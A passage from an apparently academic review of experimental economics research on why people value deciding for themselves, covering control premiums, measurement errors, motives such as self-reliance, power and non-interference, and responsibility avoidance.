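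The average student was willing to pay $2.66 for the extra time. Korting offered students a gamble with an 80% chance of being able to buy it for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being able to buy it at all. She then asked what price, with the time guaranteed to be available, would be just as good as the gamble. Being refused the time is as bad for the average student as paying $2.66 for it, so a student with no preference for control should answer about 0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53. If the student would accept a price of $1.80, the extra 27 cents is what they would pay to keep the option from being taken away.

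Korting's actual benchmark was a little higher than this, because people tend to overweight small probabilities. Even so, the average premium was $0.29, or 17%. She also tried a gamble in which the 20% event raised the price of the extra time instead of withdrawing it. Some students would have bought the time even at the higher price, so the gamble didn't reduce their control, but those students still offered fees 8% above the benchmark. Subtracting that 8% from the 17% gives her a lower bound of 9%.

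The premium rose nearly in proportion, to $0.53 when Korting doubled the chance of losing the option and to $0.59 when she doubled the stakes. This is consistent with Bartling and colleagues' finding that people value deciding more when more is at stake. The cost of keeping control also matters. In the quiz experiment, when the two estimates were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves 66% of the time, compared with a predicted 54%, but they almost always followed the estimates once the gap exceeded 20 points. People seem willing to give up an amount proportional to the stakes to keep control, but not a large share of the stakes.

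Control over an option that nobody would use was worth very little. Students valued the price-rise gamble more than the blocking gamble when the higher price was near what they would pay for the extra time, but the difference soon disappeared as the price rose above that. Korting suggests that a prohibitive price may annoy people about as much as a ban.

Of Korting's 180 participants, 76% had a positive premium on average across the three main decisions. Much of the difference between this and the quiz experiment, where 18 of 69 people paid to rely on themselves, comes from how the participants were counted. Under the looser midpoint rule, 45 of 68 quiz participants had a positive premium. Korting's 76% also includes people whose answers were above the benchmark by accident. If nobody cared about control and errors were equally likely in both directions, about half would still have a positive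 premium. She had also excluded another 137 people, under rules she registered in advance, because they rushed, failed attention checks, answered inconsistently or placed no value on the extra time. The 76% therefore describes only careful participants who valued the extra time they might lose.

### Could errors in the beliefs explain it?

Each of these premiums is the gap between what people did and what their beliefs or valuations imply they should have done. If a belief is measured wrongly, the premium will be wrong too.

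Participants in the quiz experiment were poor at predicting which questions they would get right. In the group with the least information, they gave themselves an average chance of about 62% on questions they went on to get wrong, and only about 5 points more on those they got right. These poor forecasts don't distort the control premium as long as people act on the beliefs they report. The premium becomes distorted when someone reports a 60% chance but acts as if it were 68%.

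Random errors of this kind can make people appear to value control when they don't. Suppose people believe they are the better bet in 59.9% of choices and always bet accordingly. Careless estimates will sometimes reverse the order of the two chances. Because people believe they are ahead more often than behind, more reversals will switch them from ahead to behind than the other way, and their stated beliefs will show them ahead less than 59.9% of the time. To bring the figure down to 56.3% without any preference for control, the errors would have to reverse 18% of the pairs. That seems unlikely in the main sessions, where participants saw their own estimates when they bet and could act on a different belief only if they remembered the questions.

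This explanation is more plausible for the 64.9% figure, because that comparison uses one group's beliefs in place of another's. Errors would still need to reverse 29% of the pairs to explain the whole gap, but a modest difference in confidence between the groups could explain part of it.

Some of the choices look careless. Of the 83 participants who had the chance to bet on themselves at a cost, 26 did so at least once. Fifteen people did the opposite and bet on a partner they had rated below themselves. Some of the 15 may dislike depending on themselves, but if most of them made a mistake, a similar number of the 26 probably did too.

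Another error works in the opposite direction and lowers the measured premium. The method for rewarding honest estimates lets a participant who overstates her confidence raise the chance that her earnings depend on her own answer rather than on a lottery. Someone who likes to depend on herself therefore has a reason to exaggerate. *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) found that people exaggerate by 18% under this method in order to gain control. A participant who believes she has a 60% chance of being right would then report 71%. If she gives her partner 65% and bets on herself, she appears to be maximizing her earnings, and her premium doesn't appear in the results. Owens and colleagues anticipated this bias, which is one reason they call their estimate a lower bound.

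The premium in the shapes experiment is probably too large for overconfidence to explain. For their choices in the half with gains to be purely financial, participants would have had to be about 82% confident in their own answers on average, and they had just spent 120 trials being right half the time. A single estimate of confidence at the end of the session is crude, but it is unlikely to be wrong by 25 points on average. Distrust of the adviser is harder to rule out, because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't ask whether participants believed the success rates on the screen. If participants mentally took about 30% off the value of an adviser, perhaps because they had never seen it at work, distrust could explain the whole premium.

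Munuera and colleagues did ask about both sides. Participants were fairly accurate, but their estimates rose by only about three-quarters of a point for each point of real difference, so the 13 points between 75% and 88% may have felt like 10. Korting asked students twice what the extra time was worth to them, and the second answer was higher ($2.89 on average). Using that answer as the benchmark lowers the premium from 32% to 22% for the doubled probability and from 21% to 12% for the doubled stakes. Errors in the benchmark could therefore account for a third or more of some estimates, though probably not for all of the premium.

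### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Study | What happens if the person doesn't decide | Average premium | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | A partner's answer determines the payoff | $0.62 to $1.19 (8% to 15%) | Average winnings from the bets |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, gains | An algorithm picks, for a fee | £2.50 (31%) | Value of the adviser at the point of indifference |
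| Munuera and colleagues | A computer picks | 13 points (15%) | Chance of reward when the computer picks |
| Korting, first gamble | The option to buy time may disappear | $0.29 (17%) | Flat fee expected from someone with no preference for control |

Three of the four studies give figures close to 15%, and the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues gave 16.7%. This agreement is mostly a coincidence of what the sacrifices were divided by. Munuera and colleagues report 17% because they divide the 13 points by 75, but if they are divided by the 88% that people gave up, as in the quiz example, the figure is 15%. Participants in the quiz experiment expected to win far more often than they did. Dividing their sacrifices by the roughly $12 they thought a bet was worth gives 5% to 10%.

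The three studies in which people gave up some of their chance of a fixed prize allow a fairer comparison. People gave up 3 to 6 percentage points in the quiz experiment and 13 in the image task. In the shapes task, the £2.50 they gave up is equivalent to a 25-point chance of winning £10. The largest amount is at least four times the smallest.

The premium was smallest where people could most easily see what they were giving up. Quiz participants saw two percentages side by side, and the larger one was the better bet. Participants in the image task had to remember what they had learned by trial and error, and those in the shapes task had to combine a success rate with a fee 120 times. Some of the apparent preference for control in the last two tasks may be reluctance to do arithmetic. But the visible numbers in the quiz may instead have suppressed a real preference for control, which is how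 Owens and colleagues interpret the result. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including whether money was at stake and whether the alternative was a person or a machine.

The tasks also differ in how competent people feel at them. In an online appendix, Benoît and colleagues (2020) cite earlier studies suggesting that people who are more confident in their performance tend to bet on themselves more than the odds justify. If so, the same person might give up a good deal to keep a decision in a field she knows well and nothing in one she doesn't, and an average of the two would not describe her behavior in either field.

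## How many people want to choose, and how many would rather not?

An average premium combines people who would pay to keep a decision with people who would pay to get rid of it, so the two groups partly cancel out. In the quiz experiment of Owens and colleagues, 6 of 69 people were willing to pay to avoid relying on themselves, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. Freundt and colleagues measured the preference in a much larger sample, with a task simple enough to run online.

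### Two lotteries worth the same

The study ran in June 2021 and January 2022 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries, A and B. Lottery A always had a 75% chance of paying 1,600 points and a 25% chance of paying 600, an average of 1,350. Lottery B had equal chances of paying 600 points or a larger prize, X, which varied between 1,890 and 2,840 points from one choice to the next.

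When X is 2,100, lottery B also pays 1,350 points on average. But B is riskier, so a cautious person needs a larger X to like the two lotteries equally. One participant picked B whenever X was at least 2,200 and A whenever it was 2,180 or less, so the researchers put her point of indifference at 2,190. At that point B pays 1,395 on average, and the extra 45 points make up for its greater risk.

A program chose almost every new X to make the answer as informative as possible. It allowed for people sometimes picking the lottery they like less, and estimated each participant's consistency and point of indifference. If someone picked B at 2,200 and then A at 2,300, for instance, the program used later questions to recheck its estimate.

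In the second step, each participant saw lottery A next to the version of B that she apparently liked just as much. One of the two would determine her earnings, and either she or a stranger would pick it. In each of ten questions, she could click "I choose" and pay a price, or click "I delegate" and pay nothing. The price differed in each question. Prices went up to 600 points, and some were negative, meaning she would get a bonus for choosing. The stranger was another participant who received a fixed payment whatever he picked.

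Suppose a participant would be as happy with 1,300 points for certain as with either lottery. Choosing is then worth 1,300 points to her. Delegating is worth the same, whatever chance she thinks the stranger has of picking A. If she thinks it is 90%, for example, delegating is worth 0.9 × 1,300 + 0.1 × 1,300 = 1,300. The instrumental benefit B in the formula G = B + d is therefore zero, and the highest price she will pay to choose is d. Someone who cared only about outcomes would delegate at every positive price and take every bonus.

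### A majority, and a large minority

On average, the 1,422 participants would give up 67 points to choose, or 5% of lottery A's value of 1,350 points. A minority with a strong wish to choose pulled this average well above the median of 12 points. The table also shows several checks and variations.

| Sample | People | Would pay to choose | Zero | Would pay to delegate | Mean (points) | Median (points) |
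|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, main result | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 | 12 |
| Online, most consistent participants only | 696 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76 | 12 |
| Online, nobody excluded | 1,792 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 74 | 19 |
| Laboratory | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 | 0 |
| Online, coin as delegate | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 | 0 |

People who were willing to give up points to choose would give up 184 on average, or 14% of the lottery's value. Half of them would give up at least 136, so about 27% of all participants would give up a tenth or more of the lottery's value to make this one choice. People who were willing to give up points to delegate would give up 119 on average, or 9%.

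Whichever arrangement they preferred, participants would pay an average of about 131 points to get it. That is nearly twice the net figure of 67, so the 5% understates how much people care who decides. The 131 is probably too high, however, because careless answers in either direction add to it.

People in the zero group refused every price for choosing and accepted every bonus for it. Freundt and colleagues never offered a price of exactly zero, because people with no preference would have had to pick between choosing and delegating. The smallest price was 10 points, so someone whose preference was worth 5 points would also count as zero. At the extremes, 30 people paid every price the program offered them, and 5 delegated whatever the bonus for choosing. Without these 35 people, the mean falls to 58 points.

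Few personal characteristics predicted who wanted to choose. On average, men would pay about 33 points more than women. Willingness to pay also rose by about 7 points for each step on a 0-to-10 scale of self-rated willingness to take risks. Age, income and education made no clear difference.

Ten points were worth less than a penny online, so the average participant gave up less than 7p. Because these sums were so small, the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, where 1,000 points were worth 5 Swiss francs. In each session, they drew one student at random to be the delegate for everyone else. Students were willing to pay 43 points on average, and nearly a third had no measurable preference. The drop from the online average isn't statistically significant, but a drop of a third is hard to detect with 123 people. In cash, the students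 gave up several times more than the online participants, which fits the earlier findings that people value deciding roughly in proportion to the stakes.

Neither sample represents the general population. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz used large general-population samples in nine countries and found that the preference is widespread but varies sharply in strength between countries. Its strength may be related to attitudes to hierarchy and not to individualism, though nine countries are too few to establish that. The 53.8% therefore describes a particular group of online participants, most of them European, choosing between lotteries.

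### Could errors in the first step produce these figures?

If the program misjudges someone's point of indifference, the two lotteries are not worth the same to her and B is not zero. Suppose one lottery is worth 1,300 points to her and the other is worth 1,320. She gets 1,320 by choosing, but only 1,310 on average if a stranger is equally likely to pick either one, so she would sensibly pay 10 points to choose even if d were zero. The same thing happens if the other lottery is worth 1,280, because she would then choose the one worth 1,300. Errors in the first step therefore raise the measured value of choosing whichever direction they go in, so they don't average out.

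Most of these errors were small. For each participant, the researchers found the range of X within which she contradicted herself, then calculated how far the estimated point of indifference lay from the other points in that range. The median distance was 25 points. Lottery B pays X only half the time, so an error of 25 points changes its average payoff by about 12 points and makes choosing worth about 6 points more than delegating, which is less than the smallest price offered. The distance was over 50 points for a quarter of participants. An error that large could make someone with no preference seem to like choosing slightly, but it could not explain a willingness to pay 136 points.

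The results also hold among the 49% of participants with the highest consistency score. They would pay 76 points on average to choose, slightly more than the full sample. A smaller share would pay to delegate, 22% compared with 27% in the full sample, so some of that 27% may have answered carelessly.

At the end, 743 participants had kept the choice and had to pick a lottery; 49.3% chose A and 50.7% chose B. This even split alone is weak evidence that the program set X accurately, since errors that favored A for some people and B for others would also produce it. But if the program had often set X too high, it would have done so most among people with a high X. Those people should then have picked B more often, and they did not.

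Freundt and colleagues left out 370 of the people who finished the study. These people had picked A even at the highest X they saw or B even at the lowest, so they had no identifiable point of indifference. Some may have had extreme attitudes to risk, and others may have clicked the same button every time. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Online Appendix*, show that these people would pay 101 points on average to choose, as one would expect if the choice had some instrumental benefit for them. Including them raises the overall mean from 67 to 74 points but changes the share of people in each group by less than two percentage points.

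### Why questionnaires don't find the same people

Asking people whether they like to choose would be much easier. In June 2021, 791 of the participants also answered four standard psychological questionnaires on autonomy in daily life, confidence in solving problems, the desire for control, and locus of control (whether people think their lives depend more on their own actions or on luck). The same people answered a World Values Survey question about how much freedom and control they had over their lives.

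The correlations between these answers and willingness to pay ranged from 0.01 to 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Even the strongest accounts for less than half a percent of the differences between people. The five measures correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.15 to 0.55.

Four of the measures may correlate weakly with willingness to pay because they measure having control rather than wanting it. But the questionnaire on the desire for control does measure wanting. For example, participants rated how much they enjoyed making their own decisions and whether they wished they could hand many daily decisions to someone else. Its correlation with willingness to pay was still only 0.06.

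One possible reason is that the questionnaire also covers leading groups, giving orders and taking part in politics, which people may want for what they can achieve by doing them. Two opposing tendencies could also cancel out, since people with little say in their daily lives may want more, while those who feel in control may see more point in choosing. Finally, choosing between two lotteries may be too unlike the situations people have in mind when they fill in a questionnaire.

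Measurement error would also weaken the correlation. Freundt and colleagues recruited new people for the second round, so we don't know how much the same person's answers would change over a month. If half of the variation in both measures were noise, a true correlation of 0.12 would show up as 0.06. The true relationship is therefore unlikely to be strong, even allowing for noise.

Researchers can use these questionnaires to learn how free people feel, but a company that used them to decide which customers to offer a choice would do little better than chance. For the same reason, finding that people who score high on desire for control behave no differently from others tells us little about people who would pay to choose.

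Questions about values may do better. Within countries, Freundt and Herz found a stronger preference for choosing among people who place more value on self-reliance and personal identity. But statements about freedom in general can overstate the preference. In *Freedom counts* (2025), 4,902 people in ten countries compared sets of options as outside observers, and an overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom. They were judging how wide a range of options people should have, not who should decide, and they gave up nothing themselves. In the lottery experiment, where people had to give something up to choose, the share who valued choosing was just over half.

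### Liking to choose, or disliking chance

To find out whether it matters who the delegate is, Freundt and colleagues repeated the online experiment in August 2023 with a coin toss in place of the stranger. A participant who delegated had a 50% chance of getting each lottery. After the usual exclusions, 195 people remained. On average they were willing to pay 33 points to choose, about half as much as with a human delegate, and 46.7% would still pay something. Among the 97 most consistent people, the average was 15 points, not significantly different from zero.

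The halving is uncertain, partly because the group was so small. The true difference between the human and the coin could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 62 points. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two delegates at random. They ran the coin version more than a year and a half after the rest and excluded Americans, who had made up almost a quarter of the January 2022 sample. Since the preference varies so much between countries, leaving them out could account for some of the difference.

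It is also unclear why anyone would pay to avoid the coin. People may feel that giving up the choice is a loss of control even if no one else takes over, or they may dislike leaving the result to chance. The calculation that set B to zero assumed that an uncertain pick between two lotteries is worth the average of the two. Economists usually assume this, but Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that it might not hold for some people.

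For the participant whose point of indifference was 2,190, delegating to the coin in effect creates a new lottery with a 37.5% chance of 600 points, a 37.5% chance of 1,600 and a 25% chance of 2,190. She likes the two original lotteries equally but might like this mixture less than either. In that case, she would pay to choose even if she didn't care who made the decision. If she liked the mixture more, she would pay to delegate, as some people do in other experiments that offer a coin flip.

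If using the coin involves no loss of autonomy, because the participant decided to toss it, the 33 points measure her dislike of chance. If the stranger's pick also seems just as random to her, the remaining 34 points must come from not wanting another person to decide for her. If using the coin does feel like a loss of autonomy, the whole 67 points could come from the wish to choose. On these assumptions, choice autonomy is worth about 2.5% to 5% of the lottery's value.

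The lower figure may still be too high, because people knew the coin's odds but not the stranger's. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) accept in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, an earlier version of the study, that some people may dislike unknown odds even when the odds don't affect the value of what they get. They argue that not knowing what will happen is part of losing control of a choice.

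Some of the people who would pay to delegate seem to like randomness. People who had contradicted themselves a little in the first step were willing to pay the least to choose, 44 points on average, and 34% of them would pay to delegate. People who like to randomize would probably switch back and forth between the lotteries when the two were nearly equal, then pay someone else to pick. But people who enjoy choosing may also be more attentive, and therefore more consistent. And anyone who wants randomness could toss a coin in her head for free, so a taste for randomness explains paying a delegate only if people find mental coin tosses hard.

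In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde let people in a large German sample take a preselected lottery or choose between two others. They estimate that the average person would pay to avoid the additional choice, though about 41% would pay to make it. People knew which lottery had been preselected, so choosing didn't spare them any uncertainty about which one they would get. One would expect a negative average if much of the premium in the other experiment came from a dislike of chance. The negative average could also mean that people saw the preselected lottery as a recommendation, or that they didn't think another choice was worth the effort.

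Both experiments also measure the preference only in people who have just been offered a choice. Freundt and colleagues point out that a participant who pays to keep a choice might have been happier if she had never been offered it and someone had picked a lottery for her.

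## Is it self-reliance, power or freedom from interference that people value?

The investor who turned down his colleague's free offer may have wanted to act on his own choice, or he may only have minded her choosing for him. Suppose she had offered to let a computer program pick the fund instead. He might have accepted if he only minded her choosing, but he would still have refused if he wanted to act on his own choice.

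Researchers have put forward four motives for keeping a decision. Self-reliance is the wish to act on one's own choice. Power is the wish to affect what happens to other people. Independence, or non-interference, is the wish not to be subject to another person's choice, and it resembles what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom. Aversion to paternalism is resentment at being treated as unable to choose. A mother who insists on picking her son's school could have all four. She may want to follow her own judgment, enjoy shaping his future, dislike having an official decide, and resent the official's hint that she can't choose well. All four motives belong in d, the intrinsic term in the formula, because none requires her to pick a better school than the official would.

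### Replacing the agent with a bot

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated three of these motives by changing who the agent was in the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues. They analyzed the choices of 274 students who played the principal, about half in France and half in Japan. As in Zurich, each principal set the lowest effort at which she would hand over the decision, and later priced the two gambles her answers implied.

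Some principals faced a human agent, as in the original game. Others faced a bot, a simple computer program that always picked the agent's version of the project and set its effort at random. With the bot, no person could interfere with the principal, and she had no power over anyone. Another group faced a bot that decided on behalf of a person who received the agent's earnings but had no say. These principals could affect another person's earnings without anyone being able to affect theirs.

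The intrinsic value with the bot alone therefore measures self-reliance. Including the passive person adds power, and letting that person make the decisions adds independence. The table gives the average intrinsic value in points for each version, calculated from Ferreira and colleagues' estimates for each motive.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | Motives that could play a part | France | Japan |
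|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, power, independence | 41 | 19 |
| A bot, on behalf of a passive person | Self-reliance, power | 42 | 31 |
| A bot | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter, but only the estimates for self-reliance clearly differed from zero at the usual 5% level. They were 37 points in France, worth about 90 cents, and 41 points in Japan. Power added about 6 points in France and took away 9 in Japan, while independence took away 1 point in France and 12 in Japan.

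The Japanese students valued keeping the decision from a bot about twice as much as keeping it from a person. Someone who disliked interference would do the reverse. The students may have been comfortable deferring to another person, or they may have trusted a random program less, although the method is supposed to remove the effect of trust.

The experiment might have missed a motive worth 10 points. The estimate of −12 for independence in Japan was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, which implies a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The results are good evidence that self-reliance outweighs the other two motives in this game, but they don't show that nobody cares about power or independence.

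A more serious problem is that Ferreira and colleagues don't observe self-reliance directly. They attribute to it whatever value of control remains when no other person is involved, so anything in the method that looks like an intrinsic value also counts as self-reliance. For example, principals may follow a rule of thumb of asking the agent for as much effort as they would make themselves, which they can apply to a bot as easily as to a person. Ferreira and colleagues adjusted for loss aversion, the illusion of control and scores on a reasoning test, and they found no sign in extra treatments that principals were trying to escape randomness, but none of these checks would detect the rule of thumb.

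### Paying for the right when there is nothing to choose

Students in Cologne seemed to have a different motive. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) start from the idea that a person who presses the button still isn't free if she would get the same thing whatever she wanted. They therefore define freedom as how strongly a person's own preferences determine what she gets, interference as how strongly someone else's preferences determine it, and power as how strongly her preferences determine what someone else gets.

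In its simplest form, their measure of freedom is:

F = Σ p(o, t) · log₂ [p(o | t) / p(o)]

Here t is what the person turns out to prefer, o is the outcome she gets, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Suppose there are two cards and she is equally likely to prefer either. If she chooses, she always gets the one she prefers, so p(o | t) is 1 while p(o) is ½, and F is log₂ 2 = 1. If somebody else chooses without regard to her preferences, p(o | t) is also ½, and F is 0. Replacing her preferences with the other person's gives the measure of interference.

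In the experiment, one player bid for the right to choose between two cards, one of which would pay her, for example, 75 points and the other 25. She didn't yet know which was which. The computer then drew a price at random from 1 to 100. If her bid was at least that high, she paid the price, saw which card was better for her and took it. Otherwise, the other player picked the card that was better for him from a separate pair, which left her with an even chance of 75 or 25.

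Having the right was therefore worth 75 − 50 = 25 points on average, and somewhat more to a cautious person. Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated each bidder's caution from her later choices between sure amounts and similar gambles that involved no other player. On average, bidders offered more than their caution could explain. The excess was about 20% of the difference between the two cards, or about 10 points in this example.

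In one group, the winner of the auction got a single card that always paid the high amount. She had nothing to choose and couldn't influence the other player's earnings, so the only thing she gained besides the money was that he couldn't determine her earnings. These bidders offered at least as much as the others, and in most rounds significantly more than those in the basic version with two cards. Neri and Rommeswinkel then looked for the motive that best fitted each person's bids. An aversion to interference fitted 77% of the 22 people they analyzed in the single-card group. It also fitted 56% of the 84 people in the groups with two cards, although a liking for freedom would have predicted the same bids there. Power was the best explanation for only 5% of those 84.

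Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people want decision rights because they dislike letting others interfere. But in every version of their auction, the choice went to another player rather than a computer if the bidder lost, so they could infer this dislike only from the gap between the auction and the gambles. They acknowledge that other differences between the two tasks may also contribute to the gap. For example, a bidder who bid high because she thought she would probably pay less than her bid would appear to dislike interference.

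Neither experiment had a treatment that removed the motive it found strongest, so that motive was credited with whatever the experimenters couldn't explain. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that people value acting on their own choice, but the principal made a choice in every treatment. Neri and Rommeswinkel, who concluded that people dislike interference, kept another person in every treatment. An experimenter could tell the two motives apart by running the single-card auction with a computer as the other player. If people still overbid, neither self-reliance nor a dislike of interference could be the reason.

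### The tasks or the samples?

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a difference between the tasks explains the conflict. The principal in their experiment has already chosen a version of the project and an effort level, so delegating means abandoning that plan. A bidder in Cologne hasn't seen the cards, so she has no plan to abandon. If self-reliance is a wish to carry out a decision one has already made, it would have little effect in the auction, and the dislike of interference may be the only motive left.

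Differences between the samples seem a less likely cause. All the participants were students, and neither the French nor the Japanese group showed a positive value for independence, so students in Cologne would have had to differ sharply from both. Freundt and Herz found that the wish to choose is stronger in some countries than in others, but the motive behind it may still be the same. Neither team ran both tasks with the same people, so the samples could still have played some part.

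Meemann's (2023) dissertation at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, *On the economic value of decision rights*, helps somewhat because it uses a third method. Like Freundt and colleagues, Meemann asked people how much they would pay to choose between two lotteries they liked equally. If they did not choose, chance would pick the lottery for some participants and another person would pick it for others. Across eight rounds, Meemann varied the size of the stakes, the amount of risk, and whether the lotteries involved gains or losses.

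On average, people paid to choose, and they paid more when the stakes or the risk were high. Meemann concludes that the main motive was self-determination, a wish to cause and control one's own results, which is close to self-reliance. She found a preference for non-interference only when people were choosing between losses. People valued the right to choose less for losses than for gains when chance would otherwise decide, but not when another person would. People may care less about choosing between two bad options unless somebody else would choose for them.

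This supports Ferreira and colleagues for decisions about gains, and gives Neri and Rommeswinkel some support where a person has something to lose. The coin treatment of Freundt and colleagues gives weak evidence against Ferreira and colleagues on gains, because people seemed to pay more to keep a choice from a stranger than from a coin even though the lotteries involved no losses. Freedom from interference probably matters in some situations, but self-reliance seems to be the more general motive.

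Meemann found no significant aversion to paternalism, but choosing between lotteries is a poor way to provoke it. If a person likes both lotteries equally, nobody who picks one for her can plausibly claim to know better than she does. A doctor who overrules a patient for her own good does claim to know better, so we can learn little from Meemann's result about how much the patient would give up to keep the decision.

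### Paying to decide for somebody else

The French, Japanese and German experiments found little evidence that people value power, but Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, found that many people will pay for it in a purer form. They recruited 288 Pennsylvania State University undergraduates. Each student could accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or pay a price of up to $2 to set the partner's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30. Her own earnings depended only on whether she paid, so neither self-reliance nor independence could explain a decision to pay.

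She might have paid because she wanted her partner to be richer or poorer. To check this, Pikulina and Tergiman later had her choose between the same payoffs, now fixed in advance. Suppose she had paid $1 and given her partner $5. She now had to pick between $11.30 for herself with $5 for her partner, and $12.30 each. If she had paid because she wanted her partner to have $5, she would pick the first option. If she picked the second, she had apparently paid for the right to set the amount.

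Among the 178 students whose answers followed a consistent pattern, 27.5% paid for the right to set the amount but never paid to get the same result as a fixed alternative. On average, they were willing to pay up to $1.08, or about 9% of their earnings. They gave their partners an average of $9.91, less than the partners would have got if nobody had paid. When the students repeated the first part at the end of the session, 84% fell into the same category as before, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from mistakes.

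Smaller experiments showed that this preference is narrow. Only 4% of participants paid for power alone when the recipient was a charity instead of a person, and 2% did when paying meant that a computer would draw the partner's earnings at random. Participants seem to have wanted to set the amount themselves, for an actual person, and not merely influence it.

Pikulina and Tergiman use this to explain why the other experiments found nothing. In the delegation game, a principal's effort only sets the odds that the project succeeds, so her effect on the agent's earnings depends partly on chance. A bidder in Cologne never learned which card the other player preferred, so she couldn't know whether she was helping or hurting him.

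There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that a fairly strong taste for power in a quarter of people is compatible with the finding that power doesn't matter on average. If 27.5% of people would pay $1.08 for power and the rest nothing, the average is about 30 cents, or 2.4% of $12.30. In the delegation game, where principals valued the gambles at roughly 160 points, 2.4% would be about 4 points. The French estimate for power was 6 points, and the experiment was too small to tell either figure from zero.

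The taste for power isn't confined to American students. Gomez-Martinez and Herz, in *Who Wants Power?*, found intrinsic preferences for power in general-population samples in six countries, again with large differences between people. Such preferences matter most in managers and officials, whose decisions affect others. They do little to explain the investor's behavior, because nobody else's money depends on which fund he picks.

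### When the principal is a team

Many decisions in organizations belong to a group, which raises the question of whose self-reliance is at stake. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, had some principals in the delegation game play alone and others in pairs. Partners could discuss their choices in an online chat and had to agree on them. The experiment had 210 participants, including the agents.

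On average, pairs valued the decision right as much as individuals did, and the individuals' valuations closely matched those in Zurich. Buffat and colleagues then used the chats and an end-of-session questionnaire to divide the pairs by how well they had worked together. Pairs that communicated often and agreed easily valued deciding much less than individuals did, and in many cases the value was not significantly different from zero. Pairs that talked less, disagreed more and were unhappy with the process valued it about twice as much as individuals did, and about five times as much as the pairs that worked well together. If individuals' value was close to the 16.7% in Zurich, these ratios imply about 7% for the pairs that worked well together and about 33% for the others.

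Buffat and colleagues see this as a reason for organizations to care about how teams reach decisions. But they sorted the pairs after the experiment and did not assign anyone to a difficult partner, so the causation could be reversed. A pair might have argued because one member was determined to keep control.

If the premium largely disappears when partners reason well together, part of what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance may be miscalculation. The lowest effort worth accepting from an agent is easy to get wrong, and two people who talk the problem through can catch each other's mistakes. Another possibility is that a joint decision feels less like one's own, so people lose less by delegating it. But pairs that quarreled also made joint decisions, and their premium was the highest of all. Someone who has fought for a plan may be especially reluctant to see an agent discard it.

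### What each motive predicts about a machine

If power is the motive, people's reluctance to delegate a decision should depend on whom it affects. A woman who lets software plan her own meals gives up no power over anyone, but a manager who lets it set her staff's bonuses gives up as much as if she had handed the job to a deputy. The computer version of the power experiment suggests that being the one who switches the software on would not make up for this loss. People might also care about appearing powerful. Gidseg (2026), in *Allures of Power Data*, distinguishes the holder's own awareness of her power from other people's awareness of it. A manager who cares mainly about what other people think might be content to let the software set the bonuses, as long as her staff believed that she had set them.

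If people keep decisions in their own hands because they dislike interference, the premium they place on doing so should be smaller when the alternative is a machine than when it is a person. Interference, as Neri and Rommeswinkel define it, requires somebody else's preferences to shape the result, and a program that only pursues its user's goals has no preferences of its own. But a shopping assistant that steers people toward its maker's products acts on the maker's preferences, and users who notice may resent the company much as they would resent a pushy salesman. So the premium should depend on whose preferences people think the program serves.

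If people dislike paternalism, they should accept a program's suggestions more readily than its refusals. Software that blocks a purchase because the buyer can't afford it treats her as unable to choose for herself, whatever its makers intended. It's unclear whether she would mind this more or less from a program than from a bank clerk, who, unlike the program, would be forming an opinion of her.

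If self-reliance is the motive, people should be about as reluctant to hand a decision to a machine as to another person, because either way they give up acting on their own choice. The bot in the French and Japanese experiment was a random device, so the experiment can't show whether people would feel the same about a capable assistant. If Ferreira and colleagues are right that people want to carry out decisions they have already made, someone who has made up her mind before opening the software should be more reluctant to hand over the decision than someone who consults it first.

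## When do people prefer to hand over a decision and the blame for it?

Suppose the investor's sister gives him £1,000 and asks him to pick a fund for her. He insisted on choosing his own fund, but he may be glad to let his colleague choose this one. His sister might be angry with him if it did badly. He might also feel guilty about losing her money, or regret his pick, even if she never learned who had made it. Or he may think his colleague is better at picking funds, though he still chose for himself despite thinking so when the money was his own.

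If someone doubts his own ability, the decision right has less instrumental value to him, because a colleague would probably get a better result. Fear of his sister's anger also lowers that value, because a quarrel with her would be one of the decision's outcomes. Guilt and regret come from having made the decision oneself, so they belong in d, the intrinsic term in the formula G = B + d, and can make it negative. Responsibility avoidance means giving up a decision to escape blame, guilt or regret over its result, and doesn't include handing it to someone because they are more capable.

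An experimenter can tell these reasons apart by removing them one at a time. If the investor still hands over the choice when his sister can't find out who made it, blame isn't the whole explanation. If he hands it to someone who knows no more than he does, he isn't just trying to get her a better fund.

### Escaping punishment

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to share, each worth 3 Swiss francs. One player, called the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to two receivers. He could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the receivers could give up a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

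The second player knew no more than the dictator and gained just as much from the unfair split, so the dictator couldn't expect a better decision from him. In a separate version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

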